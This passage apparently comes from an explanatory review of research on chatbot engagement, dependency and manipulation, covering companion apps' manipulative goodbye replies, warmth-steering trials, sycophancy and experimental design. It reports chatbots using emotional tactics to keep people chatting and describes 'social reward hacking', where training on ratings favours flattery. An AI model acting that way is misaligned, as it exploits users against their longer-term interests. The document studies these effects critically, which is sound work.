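The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the control reply. (The paper's "14x more" is the increase over the control.) The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after the control reply. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

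De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written at least once more after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the participant restated an intention to leave, and in 43% the participant replied politely. Participants' ratings of their feelings suggested that they kept writing out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. These explanations are less certain than the replies' effect, because the researchers randomized the replies but not the feelings.

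This is good evidence that a reply can delay someone's departure, but not that it can coerce them. Participants could click the button at any time and lost nothing by doing so. They also said goodbye because the software told them to, so the experiment shows less about someone who has to leave for work. Staying longer is a measure of engagement, which has to be interpreted separately.

### Studying coercion without coercing anyone

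Researchers have very little direct evidence on whether AI systems coerce people. The goodbye experiment comes close, but its most threatening message was role-play. An experiment on real coercion would have to leave participants with no acceptable way out, but ethical research has to let them quit. Researchers therefore have to rely on less direct methods.

One is the vignette, a short scenario that people read and judge. A researcher can describe the warehouse to everyone, randomly vary whether the worker has another job available, and ask how free the worker is to refuse. This shows what people regard as coercion without threatening anybody, but not how they would act. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange on an imaginary app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 74 after a reply in which the chatbot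 described grabbing the user's arm and 46 after a neutral reply. In the live experiment, the arm-grabbing reply had kept people chatting for longer. Both results can be true, since someone may stay to argue today and delete the app tomorrow, but the vignette alone would have missed the longer chats.

Researchers can observe how people behave under threat if the stakes are small and reversible. For example, a chatbot could threaten to take back 20p of a £2 bonus unless the participant completes a dull questionnaire. Half the participants, chosen at random, would learn before deciding that the threat no longer applied, and everyone would eventually receive the full £2. The difference in compliance between the two halves would measure the effect of the threat. But almost anyone can afford to lose 20p, so the study would test only mild pressure, and its results might not hold for someone who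 could lose a job.

Researchers can study serious threats through complaints, court files, chat logs and cancellation records without exposing anyone to new harm. Complaints can show that something happened, but not how often, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it. Researchers can learn more by comparing records from before and after a company changes its policy. If a service lets customers cancel with a button instead of a phone call and monthly cancellations rise from 2% to 5%, while a similar service that changed nothing stays at 2%, the call requirement had probably been keeping customers who wanted to leave.

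## Engagement and dependency

Engagement includes how willingly a person uses a system, which a message count doesn't measure. A company that tracks only messages would count the tactics some companion apps use when people say goodbye as a success, although people seem to have stayed out of curiosity and anger more than enjoyment.

Usage logs are an even poorer guide to dependency, because they don't record craving, distress or failed attempts to cut down.

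### Heavy use, need and reliance

Here are four invented chatbot users:

| User | Use | A week without the chatbot | What this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman practises Portuguese before moving to Lisbon | 90 minutes a day | She practises with a podcast | High engagement without dependency |
| A man says goodnight to an AI companion that he no longer enjoys and has twice failed to give up | 5 minutes a day | He sleeps badly and keeps checking whether it is back | Dependency with little engagement |
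| A blind man has a chatbot read his letters aloud | 20 minutes a day | He waits for a neighbour to help | Ordinary reliance |
| A woman follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a tax deadline | 3 minutes, once | She doesn't notice | Over-reliance |

Relying on a tool means letting it do part of a task. One way to distinguish reliance from dependency is to offer a substitute. If another program read letters equally well, the blind man would switch without regret, but the man with the companion would still want his companion. Reliance and dependency can overlap when using a tool weakens a skill. The users of the meal planner in the supplement example could plan their own meals until they started using it, whereas the blind man already needed help with his letters before he had a chatbot.

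Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. It can happen in a single conversation, with a chatbot that the person doesn't even like. To measure it, a researcher has to mix wrong suggestions with right ones:

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions offered

Acceptance of right suggestions also matters, because a person who rejects every suggestion has an over-reliance of zero. Suppose two people each get ten right suggestions and ten wrong ones. The first accepts nine of the right ones and two of the wrong ones, and the second accepts two of each. Both have an over-reliance of 20%, but the first is much better at telling good advice from bad.

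### Minutes, return visits and addiction scales

Time is the easiest thing to record, but even a minute of use is hard to define. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures use in minutes instead of messages because people who type may put several questions into one message, while people who speak tend to ask them one at a time. For text chats, the researchers had to estimate the minutes from the messages.

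Return visits are a better sign that people want to use a system, but only when they are free to stay away. Participants in a paid trial come back for the money, and an employee may open the company chatbot because a manager requires it.

Heavy users of a chatbot can be only slightly more attached to it than other users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,743 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but the two groups gave broadly similar answers. People chose whether to fill in the survey, so the most attached users may have been over- or under-represented.

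Researchers usually measure dependency with questionnaires. Fang and colleagues used two. The first measures emotional dependence, and covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. They took its questions from the "craving" part of a scale about dependence on other people and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. The second, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers excessive and compulsive use that interferes with the rest of a person's life. Both give an average score from 1 to 5.

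Critics object that scales adapted from addiction research can label enthusiasm as illness. A keen violinist may think about music all day, play for longer than she meant to and be miserable when a broken wrist stops her. A questionnaire that counted all of these as symptoms would make her look like an addict. Fang and colleagues mention a similar pattern in research on video games, where heavily involved players, who might appear to have a problem, had better psychological and social outcomes than lonely people who played more casually.

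The objection is strong against questions about time, preoccupation and missing the activity. It is weaker against questions about lost sleep, neglected work or failed attempts to stop, because the violinist could answer no to all of those. Averaging the answers mixes the two kinds of question. On a scale with five questions about enthusiasm and five about harm, someone who answers 5 to every enthusiasm question and 1 to every harm question averages 3. Someone who answers the other way round also averages 3, but needs help far more. Averages can also mislead a company that compares two versions of its chatbot. If the new version is more useful, people may think about it more and miss it more, which raises the score although nobody is worse off. Reporting the answers about harm separately would avoid much of this confusion.

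### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI enrolled 2,539 American adults in a four-week trial, and Fang and colleagues analysed the 981 who completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day and received $100 at the end.

A computer assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest got an impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

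On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes may have come from something other than ChatGPT, such as holidays or the time of year.

Most people did roughly the required minimum. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, although it ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The results that drew the most attention compare people who used ChatGPT for different lengths of time. The table gives the difference in the final score that went with one standard deviation more daily use, after adjustment for each person's starting score, age and gender:

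| Outcome | Scale | Difference with longer use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 |

These differences are small, and most participants scored far below the top of the scales. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. Phang and colleagues also divided the participants into tenths by total use and found clearer changes among the heaviest users, who socialized less and became more dependent by the end of the trial.

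### Why longer use may not be the cause

Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so heavy and light users may have differed in other ways. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, heavy users could end the study lonelier than light users. For example, 20 of 100 participants might go through a break-up in the second week, become lonelier and start chatting for 15 minutes a day, while the other 80 carry on as before. Adjusting for everyone's loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the difference, because the break-ups came later.

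There is some evidence that people's social lives affected how much they used ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialized less at the start later used it more, although the correlation was weak (−0.09). Heavier users then socialized less as the month went on (−0.22). The least sociable participants nevertheless tended to socialize more over the month. The likely explanation is regression to the mean. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire after an unusually quiet week will probably report more company the next time, regardless of chatbot use.

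People's own choices can make usage data misleading. Phang and colleagues found that among ordinary ChatGPT users, voice conversations set off most of their automatic detectors of emotional content between three and ten times as often as text conversations. But when their trial assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly talk more emotionally. The difference among ordinary users probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

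The researchers did randomly assign each participant a version of ChatGPT and a type of topic. After controlling for time of use, emotional dependence was lower with voice than with text, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 points for the engaging voice. People assigned personal topics scored 0.06 points lower on dependence than people who could talk about anything, but 0.03 points higher on loneliness.

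Holding time equal undoes part of the randomization, because the version affected how long people used it. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, a comparison at equal times leaves that effect out. It also compares different kinds of people, since someone who spent six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice but above average for text.

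Another weakness is that the analysis leaves out about 61% of the people who enrolled. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others who skipped three days in a row, sent very few messages or filled in surveys late. People who got bored with the chatbot or found it upsetting may have been more likely to drop out or be excluded. The researchers also took their starting measure of dependence after the first week of use, so a participant who became attached within days would seem to have started that way.

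### Setting the dose of warmth

To learn what a chatbot's manner does to people, researchers can randomize the manner itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this by changing the chatbot from the inside. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and reworks them through many layers before it produces each next piece of text. The researchers gathered thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one of which tried to build a relationship with the user while the other kept its distance. They then trained a further list of numbers, the steering vector v. Adding v to the activations at one layer made the friendly reply more likely, and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely:

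new activations = old activations + λ × v

The multiplier λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 the researchers add the full vector, and at −0.5 they subtract half of it. They used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. At high doses the chatbot jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in the user and expresses interest in the user's life. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed more relationship-seeking in proportion to the dose, and its coherence stayed about the same.

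A written instruction such as "be warm" would be simpler than steering, but users can get a chatbot to stop following it. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, the steered models' scores changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions changed by about 4 points.

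Besides making the model warmer, the steering vector made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with them. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants experienced. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore be due to the model agreeing with users more.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A computer assigned each person a dose, a subject (their own emotional life or debates about UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% finished. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

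### What a month of friendliness changed

Kirk and colleagues compared people whose chatbot had a positive dose with people whose chatbot had a negative one. The first seven rows of this table are in points on 0–100 scales, and the last two are in standard deviations:

| Measure | Friendly chatbots minus distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
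| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

People found the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued linearly, which is uncertain, the ratings would be level after about 12 more sessions.

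Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all doses, and a little faster with the friendly chatbots. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood, whereas in a deepening friendship one would expect them to feel more understood as they became more attached.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and people liked the full dose less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine that claims too much emotion or lived experience puts people off. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model behaved like one at a dose of 0.28. On this estimate, a somewhat warmer model would have been closer to the peak.

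The results for health are fairly precise. The confidence interval for emotional health excludes an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. But this difference is between a friendly chatbot and a distant one, so it doesn't show whether a month of talking to either is better than not talking to a chatbot at all. The average could also conceal harm to some people.

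People who talked about their emotions for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have harmed anyone, since people who had them for a month were about as well as people who had only one session, while people who debated policy for a month were better off than those with one session. The comparison with single sessions is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long or the single-session trial, but it suggests that emotional conversations took up time that could have gone to something more helpful.

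A single session with a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. This doesn't show that the wish develops only through repeated use, because the single-session group had gone a month without the chatbot when they answered, while people in the main trial answered on the last day of four weeks of use. The effect of those four weeks might also have faded if the researchers had waited another month.

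### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

People may exaggerate or misjudge their feelings in a questionnaire, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to their chatbot. Their pay was fixed, so staying took more time for no extra money.

In the four-week trial, 44% of people said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left without saying goodbye (65.6 against 35.9 on the 100-point scale), so the choice and the questionnaire answers were somewhat consistent. After a single session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which corresponds to roughly 28% of people.

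Some of the goodbyes were probably due to politeness or curiosity, since more than a quarter of people stayed to say goodbye even after a single short acquaintance. On average, friendly chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than distant ones. Goodbyes were most common at moderate friendliness, but they also became more common at the coldest setting, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings. A goodbye is therefore weak evidence that any one person is attached to the chatbot, since people may also say goodbye to be polite or to see whether a cold chatbot will say something kind.

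### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure that an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may strongly want to play a slot machine that he hardly enjoys any more. Dependency as defined here resembles wanting without much liking, because the need persists after the pleasure or benefit has gone.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by sadness at parting. They conclude that the two began to separate over the four weeks, a pattern they also traced in individual participants. The falling ratings, growing sadness and greater wish for future companionship fit that conclusion.

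Sadness at parting is not quite the same as wanting, though, and the study measured sadness with only one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The average rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations ended for good. Some participants may have been sad to lose an interesting and paid routine, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. That could explain a rise over time in every group, but it explains the gap between friendly and distant chatbots less well, because both groups were losing the same pay and routine.

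A single question also picks up more chance variation than the average of several. If a person's answer to one question varies by 20 points for reasons unrelated to attachment, the average of their answers to four such questions varies by only 10, if the errors are independent. In a randomized trial with about 2,000 people, this noise mostly makes the estimate less precise without pushing it in one direction. Ambiguous wording is harder to fix, because adding participants doesn't show what they meant by "sad". In the researchers' favour, they chose this question before collecting the data.

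Their measure of reliance mixes wishing to talk to the chatbot between sessions, which could be a sign of dependency, with having used its information or advice, which people also do with a good reference book. Emotional conversations raised this score by 8.6 points compared with political ones, over three times as much as friendliness did. That may be partly because advice about one's own life is easier to act on than arguments about government policy.

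None of these questions covered whether people had tried to cut down and failed, or had neglected something else to keep chatting. The trial is therefore good evidence that friendly chatbots increase attachment and the intention to return, but it did not directly measure dependency in the full sense.

The MIT and OpenAI trial partly agrees with Kirk and colleagues. People who used text became more dependent than people who used the engaging voice, and the text version was also the warmest of the three by the researchers' count. It gave empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. But people depended slightly more on the neutral voice than on the engaging one, even though the neutral voice was much less warm.

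### Memory, closeness and bad suggestions

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of its users made little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, tested the common expectation that memory strengthens people's bond with a chatbot. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

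Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. Closeness rose by 0.15 steps per session, or about 0.6 over the five days, at a similar rate in all three groups. Average closeness over the week was 4.16 with no personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile, so personalization had no detectable effect. The researchers attribute the rise to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but everyone had the same five sessions, so the study did not randomly vary exposure.

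Closeness grew over five days in this trial, while the feeling of being understood declined over four weeks in the British one. The studies used different questions and chatbots, but both results would fit a bond that grows during the first week and then weakens. A five-day trial would be too short to detect the weakening.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested over-reliance. After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each use that was physically possible and another $2 if every use on their list was possible. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how many of the impossible suggestions each person copied.

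People with a personalized chatbot copied an estimated 0.12 more impossible suggestions with memory and 0.17 more with the profile, but neither difference was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the standard errors gives a range of about 0.25 fewer to 0.5 more suggestions for each effect, so a large effect on this task is unlikely.

The task is questionable because at least two of the "impossible" uses are possible. A straightened steel paperclip can replace a compass needle after someone strokes it with a magnet, and a few paperclips can weigh down paper in a room without a draught. Participants who accepted these suggestions may therefore have been right. The task also has little in common with the relationship advice that people had been discussing all week. Someone might trust a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister but not about office supplies, or the reverse.

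People whose chatbot had a memory copied on average about half a suggestion more, out of ten possible, than people whose chatbot had none. Akbulut and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it shows more reliance on good suggestions, which is not a problem in this task.

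After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to act on advice about their relationships, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the profile on a seven-point scale. The chatbot with memory had no stored information yet on the first day, so the instruction to personalize its replies may have caused the lower willingness in that group. Willingness then rose in every group over the week.

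Over the same five days, participants in the groups without a profile became less comfortable asking other people for personal advice. This might be an early sign that a chatbot displaces friends and experts, but testing that would require a comparison group that spent the week without a chatbot, to see whether comfort fell there too.

### How immediate ratings can favour the wrong features

Companies often train chatbots on judgements that people make after a single exchange. For example, a person picks the better of two replies, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. If people regularly pick the friendlier reply, the chatbot becomes friendlier, but nobody asks them a month later how they feel about the change.

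The British trial shows how far this can mislead. A developer who asked for ratings after the first conversation would see an 11-point advantage for the friendly chatbots, but after 20 sessions that advantage was only about 4 points. Suppose a less friendly version gave more accurate answers, and users valued this accuracy at 6 points throughout. They would rate the friendly version 5 points higher after the first conversation but about 2 points lower by the twentieth session, when the developer would already have chosen it.

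Without an opposing advantage like this, the early ratings exaggerated the difference but still ranked the chatbots correctly, since people still found the friendly ones more engaging in the fourth week. A more serious problem is that a developer can't predict from the ratings that users will be sadder when access ends, or that friendliness will bring no detectable improvement in their health.

Phang and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for a chatbot that uses social cues such as flattery or mirroring to get better ratings, at the expense of the user's longer-term interests. If flattery raises ratings, training will tend to produce it even if no one intends that. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot also increased people's wish for AI companionship, so they might later rate friendly chatbots even higher. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that training and users' preferences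 could reinforce each other in this way, but they did not test it by training a chatbot on their participants' ratings. Among the 100 models they sampled, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. Training on ratings could explain that trend, but so could companies deliberately giving their chatbots more personality.

Replacing ratings with return visits would not solve the problem, because return visits measure something closer to wanting than to enjoyment. A chatbot that people keep opening but don't enjoy would score well. Asking for ratings after a month is better, as long as the developer also asks the people who stopped using the chatbot. If 40 of 100 users leave because the constant friendliness annoys them, a survey of the remaining 60 will make friendliness look more popular than it is.

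## Designing one study that keeps the measures apart

One experiment can measure persuasion, false beliefs, attachment and pressure together if researchers can tell from its design which chatbot feature caused each effect. The protocol here tests a chatbot that recommends one of two sleep supplements, and its figures are invented except where a study is named. Dependency takes longer than one session to develop, so this version could detect only early signs of attachment.

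### Choosing the comparison

Suppose 32% of people buy the promoted supplement after talking to the chatbot. Here is its effect against four comparison groups:

| Comparison group | Buy the promoted supplement | Chatbot's effect | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 20% | 12 points | The effect of the whole conversation |
| Neutral chatbot that discusses recycling | 22% | 10 points | The effect of the sales talk, apart from the experience of chatting |
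| Leaflet with the same arguments | 27% | 5 points | What conversation adds to the arguments |
| Human adviser | 31% | 1 point | The chatbot's advantage over a person |

The chatbot is identical in every row, so a company that wanted it to look harmless could report only the last comparison, and a critic could report only the first. Effects in real studies also shrink when the control is stronger. In the political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's effect was about 10 points compared with no persuasive conversation, but only 2.9 points compared with a written message. DeepMind's information cards were also this stronger kind of control.

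Human advisers are also hard to schedule. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the software moved participants to a language model if it found no human partner within three minutes. These participants made up 47% of the language-model group. Assignment was therefore no longer fully random, and the participants who were moved may have differed from the rest, for instance because they took part at a quieter time of day. It is safer to randomize people only while both kinds of adviser are free, and to analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to.

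### Eight versions of one chatbot

A factorial design varies several features independently and tests every combination. Here there are three features with two settings each. The chatbot makes only accurate claims or includes some false ones, and its manner is warm or neutral. After five exchanges, a button appears that ends the conversation. Half the participants can press it freely, while the others read that leaving before ten more minutes have passed will cost them 50p of a £3 bonus. (Everyone eventually receives the full £3.)

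This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With 250 people per version, researchers can compare 1,000 people who heard false claims with 1,000 who did not, and both groups contain the same mix of warmth and penalties. They can use the same 2,000 people to compare warm with neutral, and penalty with no penalty. Three separate experiments of the same size would need 6,000 people. To measure how persuasive each version is overall, researchers would compare it with an extra group that has a neutral chat about recycling.

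Every participant needs to reach the exit button, because a penalty that appeared only after a goodbye would miss most of them. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in only 11.5% of conversations on the companion app Flourish and 23.2% on an older chatbot, Cleverbot.

Features can also change each other's effects. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people an expert recommendation about a fictional city's flood defences, then had them talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some assistants were warm, some explained things through the participant's job or hobbies, some had both features, and a plain version had neither. Each feature alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

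By their estimates, warmth lowered persuasion by 7 points without the personal references and raised it by about 4 points with them. The two effects average to a fall of 1.5 points, which would wrongly suggest that warmth hardly matters. Researchers should therefore report the result for each version as well as the averages.

### Checking what each change altered

Before the main trial, researchers should test all eight versions with a smaller group and measure all three features in each. They can check the chatbot's claims against evidence, then ask participants to rate its warmth and say what they think they would lose by leaving. Each change should alter the feature it targets and leave the other two about the same.

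Researchers who vary one trait should check that the change did not also affect how people perceive the others. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and attentiveness separately. People rated the attentive robot's warmth at 6.8 and the inattentive one's at 3.4, which confirms that attentiveness came across as warmth. Separating warmth from competence also requires checking that the attentive robot did not seem more competent.

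This kind of separation is difficult with language models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained on warmer versions of replies became less reliable, even though the researchers had asked for versions that preserved every factual detail. If that happened in the supplement trial, the warm chatbot would also be less accurate, and nobody could tell whether its warmth or its inaccuracy had misled people.

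One remedy is to write the claims in advance and let the chatbot change only how it expresses them, as Yazan and colleagues did with the arguments against the experts. Even so, personal references made answers about 21 words longer and made the neutral assistant seem warmer, and both features made answers easier to read. Adjusting for length in the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because the personal references themselves made the answers longer. It is better to set the length of the replies before the trial starts.

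### The expected pattern

If the design works, each change should mainly affect the measure that corresponds to it. This table gives plausible effects in standard deviations, so that measures on different scales are comparable:

| Change to the chatbot | Error in beliefs about the supplements | Sadness at parting | Staying after the exit button appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims instead of accurate ones | **0.50** | 0.00 | 0.02 |
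| Warm manner instead of neutral | 0.08 | **0.30** | 0.10 |
| Penalty for leaving | 0.01 | −0.05 | **0.60** |

The error in beliefs is the squared error from the accuracy score described earlier. As the smaller numbers show, warmth keeps some people chatting even without any penalty, so the time they stay doesn't measure pressure alone.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports a similar check. Chatbots used strategies such as stirring emotions or helping people plan how to act, and participants then rated how strongly they had experienced each process. Each strategy generally scored highest on the process it targeted. But these were all self-ratings, and people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything highly.

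### Convergent and discriminant validity in one table

To find out whether scores reflect the concept or the way of measuring it, researchers can measure every concept by at least two methods. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced this approach in 1959 and called the resulting table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one for people who stayed in the chat while the penalty applied. It measures attachment, false belief and pressure, first with a question and then through behaviour:

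| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attachment: says they are sad to part | (0.85) | | | | | |
| 2. False belief: says the false claims are true | 0.20 | (0.80) | | | | |
| 3. Pressure: says they felt unable to leave | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.80) | | | |
| 4. Attachment: returns the next day without pay | **0.55** | 0.05 | 0.40 | (0.75) | | |
| 5. False belief: bets money on the false claims | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
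| 6. Pressure: leaves once the penalty is lifted | −0.10 | 0.05 | **0.15** | −0.15 | 0.05 | (0.75) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. The bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same concept, and high values are evidence of convergent validity. For discriminant validity, each bold number should also exceed the correlations with measures of other concepts, including those that use the same method. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomics, lists these criteria in full.

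False belief passes easily. Attachment passes narrowly, because its bold figure of 0.55 is just above 0.50. Pressure fails, because the question about feeling unable to leave correlates far more with attachment (0.50 and 0.40) than with leaving once the penalty is lifted (0.15). Some participants who said they felt unable to leave probably meant that they would miss the chatbot. A better question would be "Would leaving have cost you money you didn't want to lose?"

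Failures like this occur in published tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests. In one popular test of social bias, a model reads only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on this test were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

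The matrix compares people, but developers often want to compare chatbots. The petition experiments' finding that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated comes from comparing 15 combinations of model and instructions. The correlation between their effects on support for a petition and their effects on signing it was 0.05. With only 15 points, a rough calculation gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the true correlation, so a moderate one remains possible. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy that did well on attitudes raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies.

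### Why one manipulation score is a poor summary

Suppose a regulator scores two supplement sellers from 0 to 100 on false beliefs, attachment and pressure. The first scores 80, 10 and 10 because it invents clinical trials. The second scores 10, 10 and 80 because it charges customers to leave. Averaging the three scores gives both sellers a "manipulation score" of about 33, even though the first seller's claims need fact-checking and the second seller's customers need to be able to leave for free.

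Changing the weights doesn't help much. If false beliefs count double, the first seller scores 45 and the second 27.5. If pressure counts double, the order reverses. The ranking depends on a judgement about which harm is worse, and readers can't see that judgement in a single score.

Combined scores are useful for some purposes. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. It helps staff decide quickly whether a baby needs attention. A regulator could similarly use a combined score to decide which chatbots to inspect first, as long as the inspectors also see the separate scores.

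### What counts as a worse decision

Participants in the supplement trial should choose with real money and receive what they choose. They should make the choice on a separate page after the chat has ended, so that they aren't answering to please the chatbot and it can't intervene at the last moment. The petition experiments used a separate website, where participants had to enter their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

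A changed decision may be an improvement, so researchers need a standard for a worse one. There are three main options:

- **An option inferior on every count.** The catalogue could include a supplement identical to another but more expensive. Choosing it is clearly a mistake for anyone who wants the supplement and would rather keep the money. But this catches only crude errors, and most real choices involve trade-offs.
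- **Goals stated beforehand.** A participant who says before the chat that avoiding grogginess matters most, and then buys the supplement that causes it, has probably chosen worse. The exception is someone who learned something that gave them good reason to change their goals.
- **Endorsement after full disclosure.** Participants learn which claims were false and what the chatbot was trying to sell, then choose again. Some may keep a bad choice to avoid admitting a mistake, while others may drop a good one because they are annoyed.

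Researchers can also assign participants their goals. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants received a set of values and earned $1 if they chose the policy that best fit those values, so every choice had a right answer. But the researchers excluded 182 of 413 rounds because the participant's first choice, before any persuasion, was not the best one. This suggests that people may find it hard to choose by values that are not their own.

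Agreement with the chatbot is also worth recording separately from accuracy, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and people always follow it, their agreement is 100% but their accuracy is 60%.

### A pension experiment and a hospital experiment

Two studies from 2026 measured decisions carefully, but neither could establish whether the decisions were better or worse overall.

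In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Participants then saw either a risky or a cautious AI recommendation, assigned at random, and could change their allocation. A simulation of each portfolio's returns determined a real bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20).

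The risky recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the cautious one. The two groups' final portfolios differed by 13.7 points in their high-risk share, so about 34% of the difference in advice carried over into people's choices. Across all eleven products, the figure was 37% (confidence interval 30% to 43%). Because everyone received advice, the experiment estimates the effect of one recommendation compared with the other, not the effect of consulting an AI.

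The recommendations changed how much risk people took, but had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, the extra return expected for each unit of risk. This standard depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that the products' returns were uncorrelated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the recommendation that had the better Sharpe ratio would have the worse one.

People's own judgement was no better a standard. Afterwards, 27% said their original portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. The researchers asked about risk tolerance only after the task. Asking beforehand would have shown whether the risky advice led cautious people to take more risk than they wanted.

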